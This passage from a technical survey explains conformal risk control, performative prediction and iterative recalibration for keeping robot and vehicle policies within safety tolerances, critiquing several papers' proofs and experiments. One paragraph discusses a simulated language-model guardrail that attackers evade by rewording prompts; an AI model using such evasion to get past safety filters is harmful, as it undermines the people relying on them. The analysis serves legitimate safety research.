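The rule for choosing a setting builds on *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal calibration from margins to any loss between 0 and a maximum B. The operator averages the loss over the calibration runs and one imaginary run with loss B, then picks the least cautious setting that keeps this average at or below ε. The expected loss of a new run is then at most ε, provided a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A conformal margin is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the score exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise.

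Caps on a policy don't satisfy that condition. The cap changes how often the robot sets off, not whether setting off causes a violation, and in general the average risk can rise and fall as β grows. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the smallest β, which gives the most cautious policy, and work upward. For each β, they reweight the old runs for the capped policy and add an imaginary violation with the largest weight a new run could have. They stop when this adjusted risk exceeds ε and keep the last β that passed, so every smaller β they checked also passed.

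At β = 1, runs in which the robot set off have a weight of 1.67. The two violations and the imaginary one then give an adjusted risk of 3 × 1.67 / 1,001.67, or 0.499%, so the search stops at a β just above 1. The robot can set off 16.7% of the time, although 25% would have been safe. With 10,000 old runs in the same proportions, it could set off 23.8% of the time.

To follow the capped policy, the agent can use *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from π_new, keeps it with probability min(1, β · π_0/π_new), and otherwise draws again. With β = 1, the robot keeps every decision to wait and one in five decisions to set off, which takes 1.67 draws per action on average. For small β, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient. A language model can calculate the probability of one text, but rescaling would require a sum over all possible texts, which it can't calculate, so it needs a procedure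 like this. The operator can also change the tolerance later without retraining.

### The guarantee and its excess term

Searching from cautious to bold isn't enough for a guarantee. For losses that depend directly on the setting, Prinster and colleagues construct an example with three loss functions in which the search always ends at the setting where the remaining function has its highest loss. The expected loss is then 1.5 times the tolerance. Their theorem for capped policies therefore includes an extra term:

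expected loss ≤ ε + B · K · ν.

K bounds how fast the weights change as β changes, and ν bounds how far the chosen β moves, on average, when one calibration run is replaced by another. The excess is small if no single run has much influence on β. An operator can in principle check K because it depends only on the agent's own policies, whereas the corresponding condition in other uses of conformal risk control concerns how the loss behaves.

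For the robot at the kerb, the excess is roughly half a percentage point, about the same as the tolerance. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average violation probability is at most about 1%, which is no better than deploying the new policy without a cap. The procedure's actual average in this example is lower, at about 0.4%.

The theorem's guarantee is marginal, not calibration-conditional, so the violation probability can vary a good deal around that average from one calibration dataset to the next. In about 14% of cases, 1,000 runs of the old policy contain no violation. The search then lets the robot set off about half the time, with a violation probability of about 1%.

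The theorem also assumes exact weights. After the first update, the data come from several policies, each dependent on earlier data, so computing the exact weights requires summing over every order in which the observations could have occurred. For 20 past observations and a new one, there are about 5 × 10^19 orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from samples. The true maximum may be higher than any sampled weight, so the practical version can be less cautious than the theorem requires.

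The distribution of contexts must also stay the same. If the kerb gets busier in December, the operator may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk. Over a whole delivery trip, what the robot observes later depends on what it did earlier, so it can't draw a complete trip and discard it. The operator would have to cap each decision separately, and the ratios would multiply across steps again.

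### Three experiments

The medical question-answering experiment tests the extension of conformal risk control to losses that can rise or fall as a threshold gets stricter. It involves no policy change. Prinster and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo answers that another model had split into separate claims, and removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which a stricter threshold can increase by removing true claims first. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the average loss at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, though one of these, Learn Then Test, has to be more cautious because it gives a stronger, high-confidence guarantee.

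Prinster and colleagues used capped policies in their second experiment, on active learning, where a learner chooses which records to add to its training data. The three datasets covered robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. They marked some records as infeasible, mostly in the regions where the learner was most uncertain and so most likely to choose records. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without a cap, perhaps because the learner wasted fewer choices.

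In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Training rewarded improvement over several rounds. Without the caps, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to nearly 80%. The caps kept that share under control, and with tolerances above 0.6 the optimisation did slightly better than without them.

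An infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation, so a tolerance of 0.6 can make sense there. A tolerance of 1% or less is much harder to meet, because the imaginary violation alone can reach that limit.

### Deciding whom to treat

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes a related method for deciding who should receive a treatment. While Prinster and colleagues limit the average loss under the new policy, this method limits the probability that the policy treats someone who would have done better untreated. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because the data include each person's outcome with treatment or without it, but not both.

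Their method uses two kinds of people as a proxy for those whom treatment would harm: treated people with bad outcomes, who might have done better untreated, and untreated people with good outcomes, who might have done worse with treatment. These people form the calibration set. The method ranks each new person against them, using a score learned from separate data, and treats the new person only if the ranking gives strong enough evidence against harm. If the experimenters assigned treatment with different probabilities to different groups, the method weights each person in the calibration set by one over the probability that someone with the same characteristics enters it.

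Data from a randomised experiment are close to ideal for reuse. The old policy assigned options at random with known probabilities, and everyone had some chance of receiving either one, so neither option is missing from the data. The guarantee then holds at the stated tolerance for any sample size, without an excess term, although it too is marginal. If the operator has to estimate the treatment probabilities, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the estimates of either the weights or the outcomes are good.

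Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy belief. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. In a test group of 667 people, with a tolerance of 2.5%, they compared several rules:

| Rule | People treated | Estimated harm rate | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
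| Conformal rule, aiming for good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal rule, aiming to treat many | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The conformal rules kept most of the benefit while leaving out fewer than a tenth of the participants. The harm estimates are deliberately pessimistic, but their standard errors are about one percentage point, so the test group alone can't confirm that the true harm rate is below 2.5%, and the evidence for that bound comes from the theorem.

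The theorem assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. This is reasonable for separate conversations with a chatbot, as long as the participants don't later persuade each other. The assumption fails for robots at a junction, where setting off may be safe for one robot only if the others wait. The operator would have to treat the whole group as one unit and randomise its joint actions. Twenty robots that can each wait or set off have 1,048,576 possible joint actions.

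## When other agents respond to the policy

Reweighting old runs does not work for a robot whose planner always chooses the same path in the same situation. When the operator widens the robot's safety margin, the robot takes paths that the old runs don't contain, and the people around it move differently too. A pedestrian who used to pass close to the robot may now hesitate, or speed up to get through the gap. An *interaction-driven shift* is a change in the distribution of runs that arises because other agents respond to a changed policy, even if those agents have learned nothing new.

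Calibration becomes circular when other agents respond to the policy. The safety margin determines the policy, the policy changes how others move, and their movements determine how large a margin the robot needs. Calibration runs measure the margin needed under the policy that produced them, no matter how many are done. Deploying a new margin based on those runs makes the deployment distribution differ from the test distribution, which violates premise 4.

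### Stable and optimal policies

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution it induces, so that retraining on the new data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the distribution it induces.

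Their example of a biased coin shows how the two differ. Suppose the coin's probability of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. It isn't stable, because retraining would lower it.

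A stable model may not exist. If a traffic app forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, and if the app forecasts a clear road, drivers fill it. An app retrained on each day's traffic then alternates between the two forecasts forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s · β/γ < 1.

The sensitivity s bounds how far the data distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the model's parameters. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other, when they travel as little as possible. β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes, and γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves. Retraining any two models multiplies the distance between their parameters by at most s·β/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*,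 a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. It then has exactly one *fixed point*, a model that retraining leaves unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to that model from any start.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge, but particular systems may still converge. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their records to get a better credit score, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. A version that takes one gradient step per round also converged at low sensitivity, although none of its settings met the condition in their theorem.

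Stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak, but a stable model can perform badly when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk if the sensitivity is between half the limit for convergence and the limit itself. For a robot, a margin is stable if recalibrating it in the deployed conditions would leave it unchanged. Some other policy might still have fewer collisions or get through the crowd faster.

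### Recalibrating one margin

Suppose that when the robot plans with a margin of r metres, the margin it needs to meet the tolerance is

0.5 + 0.4r.

The required margin rises with the planned margin because wider detours make pedestrians harder to predict. Suppose also that the operator makes enough runs to measure the required margin exactly, so there is no sampling error.

A planned margin of r metres is sufficient if it is at least as large as the required margin, 0.5 + 0.4r, which means r ≥ 0.83. The two margins are equal at the fixed point, 0.83 metres. The operator doesn't know the formula, so it measures the required margin, deploys that margin, and measures again.

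| Round | Planned, starting from 0 | Required | Planned, starting from 2 | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Both sequences converge to 0.83 metres, but every margin in the sequence from 0 is too small when deployed, while every margin in the sequence from 2 is sufficient. Starting from 0 is the natural choice because the first calibration data usually come from a robot without a margin. Starting from 2 makes the robot slow at first, and the operator needs some reason to believe that 2 metres is enough.

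Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.4. This factor is the *closed-loop gain*, κ. In general, κ bounds how much the required margin changes per unit change in the planned margin, and recalibration converges if κ is below 1.

If the required margin is 0.5 + 1.2r instead, recalibration from 0 gives 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and 2.68 metres, and the sequence keeps growing. No margin is sufficient, because the robot always needs at least half a metre more than it has. More data won't help the operator, who needs a policy that provokes less of a reaction, such as one that moves the robot more slowly.

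The required margin can also fall as the planned margin rises, for instance if pedestrians walk more steadily when the robot gives them more room. Recalibration then alternates between margins that are too large and too small. If the required margin is 2.2 − 1.2r, where r is the planned margin in metres, the fixed point is 1 metre, but starting from 0.9 gives 1.12, 0.86 and 1.17, each further from the fixed point than the last.

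### Two and three simulated vehicles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, apply repeated recalibration to vehicles that plan around each other's predicted paths. They call interaction-driven shift *endogenous distribution shift*. In each round they run the vehicles with the current margins, record the largest prediction error in each run, and use conformal calibration to set new margins, one for each of ten steps ahead.

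They describe a round as a map from one distribution of runs to the next, in two parts. Calibration turns the distribution into margins, and deployment turns the margins into a new distribution. Let L_CP bound the change in the margins per unit of Wasserstein distance between distributions, and let L_MPC bound the Wasserstein distance that results per unit of change in the margins. If

L_MPC · L_CP < 1,

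the map is a contraction, so the distributions and margins converge. This product is a closed-loop gain.

L_CP can be far larger than 1, the upper bound that Binny and Dixit argue holds under mild assumptions. Suppose 98.9% of runs have an error of 0 and 1.1% have an error of 1 metre, so a 99% margin must be 1 metre. If the error drops to 0 in another 0.2% of runs, the errors change by only 0.002 metres on average, but the margin falls from 1 metre to 0. The margin changes 500 times as much as the errors, so L_CP is at least 500. L_MPC can also be large, because a small change in the margin can make a planner switch from passing on the left to passing on the right.

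To steady the process, Binny and Dixit smooth the update:

new margin = (1−λ) · old margin + λ · calibrated margin.

They set λ between 0.8 and 0.9 in the main experiments. Smoothing suppresses oscillation. For example, with a required margin of 2.2 − 1.2r and λ = 0.5, a starting margin of 0.9 leads to 1.01 and then 0.999. When the required margin is 0.5 + 1.2r, smoothing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. When margins are rising, smoothing also makes each deployed margin smaller than the calibrated one. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, take a related approach by including data from earlier deployments when retraining. They prove that this converges for a broader class of problems than using only the latest data.

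In the first experiment, two vehicles crossed a circle, usually towards roughly opposite sides. One used calibrated margins, and the other reacted to it without any. The second experiment had three vehicles, all with calibrated margins. Such a system resembles what *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) calls multiplayer performative prediction, where learners are deployed together and may settle into an equilibrium.

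Binny and Dixit compared four methods. A "miss" is a true position outside the predicted region. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses (target 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
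| One-time calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration, predictor retrained each round | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the first calibration eliminated collisions. Its margins were too wide, however, and in the 9.5% of runs that failed, the vehicle didn't arrive in time, often because the two had deadlocked. Repeating the calibration reduced these delays and raised the success rate from 90.5% to as much as 97.0%, but it did not make the vehicles safer. With the best-performing method, collisions rose from 0 to 3 in 200 runs, a difference small enough to be chance.

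The three-vehicle experiment is better evidence that recalibration can matter for safety. One-time calibration missed 40.4% of positions against a target of 10%, so its margins were much too small. The same procedure was far too cautious with two vehicles, so an operator can't assume which way ignoring the shift will skew the margins.

The three-vehicle collision rates appear to count vehicles or pairs of vehicles rather than runs, because the unrounded rate for one-time calibration, 2.33%, matches 14 out of 600 but no whole number out of 200 runs. If so, between 2.5% and 7% of the runs with one-time calibration contained a collision.

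Repeated calibration without retraining did not converge with three vehicles. Binny and Dixit's stopping rule ended it after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when they continued. They conclude that the procedure's fixed point is unstable, meaning that small deviations from it grow. The margins oscillated more with less smoothing. Retraining the predictor in each round gave steadier margins and met the 10% target.

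### Safety before the fixed point

The guarantee in each round covers new runs from the distribution that produced the calibration data, which was collected with the previous margins. It carries over to the deployed policy only at the fixed point, where the old and new margins are the same. Binny and Dixit's results by round illustrate what can happen before the margins reach that point.

| Round | Two vehicles, repeated calibration: collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Three vehicles, with retraining: collisions | Misses (target 10%) |
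|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 0.3% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.3% | 0% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, the margins were too wide in the first round and too narrow in the second, when 13 of 200 runs ended in a collision. Margins can be expected to alternate like this when a wider planned margin reduces the margin required. With three vehicles, the margins were too small for three consecutive rounds. Rounds with margins that are too small do no harm in a simulator, but on a pavement each one would expose people to a robot that doesn't meet its tolerance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem with retraining in general, because a non-optimal model stays deployed throughout the process. Methods such as *Performative Risk Control* (2025) aim instead to control the risk at every step.

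An operator also has to decide when to stop updating the margins. Binny and Dixit stop when the margins change by less than a small threshold, but the fixed point can still be far away. If the last unsmoothed change was 0.1 metres, the remaining distance can be up to 0.1·κ/(1−κ). That is 7 centimetres for κ = 0.4, but 1.9 metres for κ = 0.95.

The operator can avoid relying on convergence by freezing the margin and testing the resulting policy on fresh runs, with the other agents responding to it. The usual 688 clean runs then suffice for a 1% tolerance, whether or not the margin is at a fixed point. In the scalar example with κ = 0.4, a margin of 1 metre meets the tolerance even though recalibration would reduce it to 0.9. The operator can still use the fixed point to find a good margin before certifying it with the fresh test. The certification holds only if the other agents keep responding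 to that margin in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues make the same assumption when they require a model deployed at two different times to induce the same distribution.

### Sampling error near the fixed point

Feedback also magnifies measurement errors. If the operator overestimates the 0.5 in the required margin by 1 centimetre, the fixed point moves by 1/(1−κ) centimetres, which is 1.7 centimetres for κ = 0.4 and 10 centimetres for κ = 0.9. Reducing a sampling error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data, so a high gain can greatly increase the data needed to estimate the fixed point accurately.

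*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves a similar result for conformal prediction. The sensitivity L bounds how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. For L below 1, the number of samples needed to keep the excess failure rate below a given level grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−L)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with no feedback (L = 0), that is about four times as many samples for L = 0.5 and a hundred times as many for L = 0.9. In the paper's simulations, keeping the excess below two percentage points took about 107/(1−L)² + 97 samples, which is about 200 without feedback and 1,300 for L = 0.7.

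For L of 1 or more, they prove that no procedure with a finite number of samples can guarantee both the target coverage and a useful prediction in every such environment. Their proof uses two environments, one where the probability of an outcome is always slightly above the forecast and one where it is always slightly below. The data look almost the same in both, but retraining drives the forecast towards 1 in the first and towards 0 in the second. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular system with L above 1 may still be manageable. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only on a fixed scale, such as the probabilities in their proof, because measuring the distance between predictors in centimetres instead of metres divides L by 100 without changing the problem.

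Mahrous and Di Pietro also bound the coverage lost by stopping early. If the predictor is within a distance d of the stable one and the operator calibrates it on fresh data, coverage under the stable distribution falls short of the target by at most L·d. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the shortfall is at most one percentage point, which is small if the target allows a 10% error rate but could double the error rate if it allows only 1%.

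In their model, the distribution depends on the predictor but not on the threshold that the operator calibrates afterwards. This assumption fits a bank whose applicants react to its credit scores. But a robot's margin affects how it drives, so calibrating the margin can change how other agents respond and shift the distribution again. To apply the theorem, the operator would have to treat the margin as part of the predictor.

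### Performative scenario optimisation

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, extend the idea to scenario optimisation, where a decision has to satisfy every sampled constraint. They look for a decision x* with the lowest objective value among decisions whose violation probability is at most ε under the distribution that x* itself induces. Their algorithm repeatedly deploys a decision, samples scenarios from the resulting conditions, and solves the scenario problem to get the next decision. They claim that such an x* exists, that each sampled solution is probably safe, and that the algorithm converges if the map from one decision to the next is a contraction and the number of samples grows slowly from round to round.

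The proof that each solution is probably safe contains an error. It uses the bound that a solution with violation probability above ε satisfies all N samples with probability at most (1−ε)^N. This bound holds for a decision fixed before sampling, but a solution chosen using the samples satisfies all of them by construction, so the probability is one. The polygon drawn around random points on a circle is a counterexample to this step.

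The proof then applies a union bound over subsets of samples. This can't give the stated formula either, because the bound requires more samples (1,410 instead of 688 for one decision variable at the usual tolerance and confidence). The theorem is still correct, because it restates Campi and Garatti's scenario theorem for samples from a fixed distribution.

The previous decision induced that distribution. Deploying the new decision changes it, so the theorem doesn't bound the violation probability in deployment. Zhu and Han assume elsewhere that the probability of satisfying a constraint changes by at most L_P per unit of change in the decision. Under this assumption, the violation probability after deployment is at most ε plus L_P times the distance between the old and new decisions, and this extra term disappears only as the decisions stop changing.

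A more serious problem with the convergence result is that the scenario solution approaches the worst-case solution as the number of samples grows. The result requires it to approach the best decision with a violation probability of at most ε. Suppose a robot's sideways drift is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre, and ε is 10%. The smallest acceptable margin is 0.9 metres, but the scenario margin is the largest of the N sampled drifts, which approaches 1 metre as N grows. If the drift had no upper limit, the margin would keep growing. The operator could discard a fixed share of the scenarios, as in conformal calibration, but would then need the looser bound that allows for discarding.

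The existence proof is also incomplete. It relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires any mixture of two best decisions to also be a best decision, and Zhu and Han don't show that this holds.

Zhu and Han simulate a guardrail for a language model, a filter that blocks malicious prompts. The filter is a linear classifier that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a prompt's meaning. Attackers reword their prompts in response to the filter, and the operator retrains it on the reworded prompts. Zhu and Han report that the filter and the prompts stabilize within a few rounds. They give no violation rates, so the experiment doesn't test whether the filter is safe.

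The attackers' formula, as printed, also helps the defender. The constraint requires a prompt's score for correct classification to be at least 1, and the formula has attackers maximise that score minus a penalty for changing the prompt. Suppose rewording can shift the score by 0.5. Under the formula, a malicious prompt with a score of 0.6 rises to 1.1 and satisfies the constraint. An attacker trying to evade the filter would instead lower the score to 0.1. If the simulation follows the printed formula, its convergence is little evidence of how a filter would perform against real attackers.

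## Bounding the response before the next deployment

Repeated recalibration guarantees the tolerance only at the fixed point. To make every update safe, including the early ones, the operator has to know, before deploying a policy, how strongly other agents could respond to it.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method. Each round, the method calibrates under the current policy, calculates how far other agents' paths could move when the policy changes, and enlarges the next margin by that amount before deploying the new policy. In the 2026 conference version, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues claim that, to their knowledge, these are the first valid safety guarantees for such interactive settings.

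### Deriving the update

Suppose the delivery robot plans with a margin of r metres. The operator scores each calibration run by its largest prediction error, then takes the conformal quantile q of these scores, with the Hoeffding correction. The current policy needs a margin of q.

Now imagine the same run again, with the same pedestrians, intentions and chance events, but a new policy. The method assumes a *sensitivity bound*, β. If none of the robot's control inputs changes by more than some amount, no pedestrian's position changes by more than β times that amount at any moment. A run with a score of at most q under the old policy then has a score of at most

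q + β · (largest change in the robot's control inputs)

under the new one. At least 90% of runs have a score of at most q under the old policy, so at least 90% stay within the enlarged margin under the new policy. This reasoning comes from *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for data that an adversary can alter by a limited amount. Here the policy update takes the adversary's place.

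The operator can't calculate this sum directly, because the new policy depends on the new margin. One option is to search numerically for the smallest margin that satisfies the condition, which means solving the planning problem again for every candidate. A faster option is to assume that the control inputs change by at most L per metre of margin. The closed-loop gain κ is then β·L, and a new margin r′ is large enough if

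r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

If q is at most r, the margin can shrink, so |r′ − r| equals r − r′. The condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ(r − r′), and its smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

If q is larger than r, the margin has to grow. The condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κ(r′ − r), and for κ below 1 its smallest solution is

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ).

If κ = 0.5, the current margin is 2 metres and the measured quantile is 0.8 metres, then the new margin is (0.8 + 1.0)/1.5 = 1.2 metres. Because the margin changes by 0.8 metres, the required margin can rise by at most 0.4 metres, from 0.8 to 1.2, which the new margin just covers. Plain recalibration would set the margin to 0.8 metres, a change of 1.2 metres, and the robot might then need as much as 1.4 metres.

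With a current margin of 1.0 metre and a quantile of 1.2 metres, the new margin is (1.2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1.4 metres. Plain recalibration would set the margin to 1.2 metres, but the required margin could then rise to 1.3 metres.

The rule also improves on plain recalibration in the earlier example, where the robot needs a margin of 0.5 + 0.4r, when the starting margin is 0. With κ = 0.4, it reaches the fixed point of 0.83 metres in one step, whereas plain recalibration deployed a series of margins that were all too small. Starting from 2 metres, the rule gives 1.50, 1.21 and 1.05 metres. This is slower than plain recalibration because the rule is designed for cases where the required margin rises as the planned margin shrinks, and in this example it falls.

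If κ is 1 or more, the margin can't grow safely, because each extra metre could raise the required margin by a metre or more. The margin can still shrink, since the first formula works for any κ, but a large κ makes the steps small.

### Convergence and the limit of one third

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margins converge if κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors vanish. Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1+κ) when the margin shrinks and at most 2κ/(1−κ) when the margin grows. The proof applies the larger factor to every round, and that factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3.

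This condition is stricter than necessary if the operator can measure q exactly, because the rule then converges for every κ below 1. In that case, a margin above the fixed point never drops below it, since the rule already allows for the strongest response that κ permits. Each update multiplies the margin's distance from the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1. A margin that starts below the fixed point jumps to it or above it in one update, and then converges in the same way.

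With finite samples, an unlucky calibration can push the margin below the fixed point again. The growth formula then multiplies any error in q by 1/(1−κ), so with κ = 0.6, an error of 10 centimetres in q changes the next margin by 25 centimetres.

### A car and a pedestrian

In the first experiment, a simulated car drove to a goal while a pedestrian walked through the same area. The pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly as the car got closer, but the predictor assumed a constant walking velocity. The planner had to keep the two at least 0.8 units apart throughout each 50-step run. Each round had 1,000 calibration runs, with a target of 90% and a confidence of 95%.

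The margin started at its maximum and settled near 0.78, while coverage remained at the target. The numerical search and the explicit formula reached the same final margin. As the margin shrank, the car could take a more efficient route.

Plain recalibration had coverage near zero in the early rounds and recovered only after its margin stabilised. This is probably because a car with a very wide margin barely disturbs the pedestrian, so the first calibration returns a small margin, and the car then drives much closer and makes the pedestrian leave the predicted path. A margin of about 0.54, calibrated on runs without interaction and never updated, also had coverage near zero.

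Missed predictions in this experiment aren't collisions, and many of them may have increased the distance between the car and the simulated pedestrian, who always moves away from it. The experiment is good evidence that plain recalibration can invalidate the statistical guarantee, but weaker evidence about how many people that would endanger.

### Five other quadcopters

The second experiment placed one controlled quadcopter among five others that followed learned navigation policies. Each round had 200 calibration runs and 100 evaluation runs, and κ was 0.6. The first measured quantile was about 1.31 metres. With a starting margin of 8 metres, the next margin was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the margin had fallen to 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal.

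The value of 0.6 is above the limit of 1/3, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment. The margin still settled, as expected of a sequence that starts high and mostly shrinks.

All four methods in the comparison, including plain recalibration, avoided every collision, so the experiment can't show that the extra term makes flight safer. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together with agents that avoid collisions, so they barely changed their behaviour when the margin shrank. The results support this explanation, because the required margin fell by only about 0.3 metres while the planned margin fell by about 7 metres. The average response was 0.04 metres per metre.

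They also report that their rule reached a smaller final margin than plain recalibration. Both rules settle only at a margin equal to the measured quantile, and if 0.6 bounded the response, there could be only one such margin. So either plain recalibration had not settled, the difference is due to sampling error, or the response is stronger than 0.6 somewhere.

The calculation for five neighbours has a further problem. The researchers computed a separate quantile for each of the other quadcopters and used the largest as the common margin, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". The largest quantile doesn't guarantee this, because it covers each quadcopter separately in at least 90% of runs, and different quadcopters may exceed it in different runs. If each of the five exceeds the margin in a different 10% of runs, all five stay within it in only 50%. The union bound guarantees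 only this 50%, and with only 75% confidence, because each of the five quantiles is valid with 95% confidence.

The actual margins were better than this because the Hoeffding correction is very conservative. With 200 runs, it sets each quadcopter's quantile at the 198th smallest score. By the exact binomial calculation, each quadcopter then exceeds its quantile in at most about 4.1% of runs, with 99% confidence. Joint coverage for all five is therefore at least 79% with 95% confidence, which is still below the target.

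The simplest fix is again to score each run by the largest error among all five quadcopters. With that score, 200 runs are enough for the 90% target. Splitting the tolerance and δ five ways instead would take at least 228 runs with the exact binomial rule, and more than 5,700 with the Hoeffding correction.

### Where the sensitivity bound comes from

The method assumes that the operator knows a safe starting margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the robot may follow. Such a margin may not exist, as in the example where the robot always needs 0.5 + 1.2r. On a crowded pavement, the planner may also find no path that leaves 8 metres free. The operator could test the first policy, but the test would expose people to a policy not yet known to be safe. Only the first round depends on knowing a safe margin in advance, because later guarantees come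 from fresh calibration runs.

The sensitivity bound is a harder assumption to meet because it must hold in every round. It requires the other agents' movements to be Lipschitz continuous, which rules out abrupt decisions. For example, if a pedestrian crosses only when the robot is at least four seconds away, a robot that arrives a hundredth of a second earlier can shift the pedestrian's final position by several metres.

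The planner's decisions must also not change abruptly when the margin changes slightly. The paper proves this for convex planning problems with a unique, well-behaved solution, but steering around a pedestrian isn't convex, and a slightly wider margin can make the robot pass on the other side. The numerical search doesn't need L because it checks the planner's actual output for each candidate margin, but it still needs β.

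Even for smooth responses, the formula for β can be too pessimistic to use, since it grows exponentially with the length of the run. Applied to the car and pedestrian, with the simulation's units read as metres and seconds, it gives a β of at least 190 even if the two never come within 0.8 metres of each other. That β would allow a change of 1 metre per second in the car's velocity to shift the pedestrian by 190 metres, but the car can push the pedestrian by at most 5 metres during a run, so two runs can't differ by more than 10 metres. Moving the car's path by 1 metre within 5 seconds takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 metres per second, so κ would be at least 38, while the growth formula needs a κ below 1.

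The researchers therefore suggest estimating the bound from data. The operator tries a grid of margins, measures how much the control inputs and the other agents' paths change from one margin to another, and takes the steepest change as the estimate. Under mild assumptions about how densely the data cover the possible cases, the estimate is a valid upper bound with confidence 1−δ_β. The confidence in the safety guarantee then drops from 1−δ to 1−δ−δ_β.

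Such an estimate is easy to make in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same random events against two policies. On a real pavement no pedestrian repeats a run exactly, so the operator can't directly observe the difference that β describes. To try several margins, the operator also has to deploy policies before certifying them. The operator can still miss a steep response between two grid points, such as when a pedestrian hesitates only at one distance.

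If κ underestimates the true gain, the deployed margin may be too small. In the example with a current margin of 2 metres and a quantile of 0.8, the rule with κ = 0.5 deploys a margin of 1.2 metres, but the robot may need 1.44 metres if the true gain is 0.8.

### Confidence over twenty rounds

Each guarantee applies to one update. With δ = 0.05, the calibration in any given round has up to a 5% chance of failing, in which case the next policy may exceed its tolerance. Over the 20 rounds of the car experiment, the union bound on the chance of at least one failure reaches 100%, so it gives no assurance that all 20 policies meet the tolerance.

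Because each round uses fresh runs, the operator can multiply the confidences instead. The probability that all 20 calibrations succeed is then at least 0.95^20, or about 36%. This bound is still too low to support a safety claim about the whole sequence.

To reach 95% confidence for the sequence, the operator can set δ to 0.0025 in each round. With 1,000 runs, this raises the Hoeffding threshold by only 16 places in the sorted list of scores. At the quadcopter experiment's 10% tolerance, the Hoeffding correction would need 300 runs to provide this confidence, but the experiment had 200. The exact binomial rule could provide it with 200.

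The tolerance also applies separately to each round. With a 10% tolerance and 1,000 runs per round, the guarantee permits an average of 100 violations per round, or 2,000 over 20 rounds, even if every calibration succeeds.

### Controllers that react to the current state

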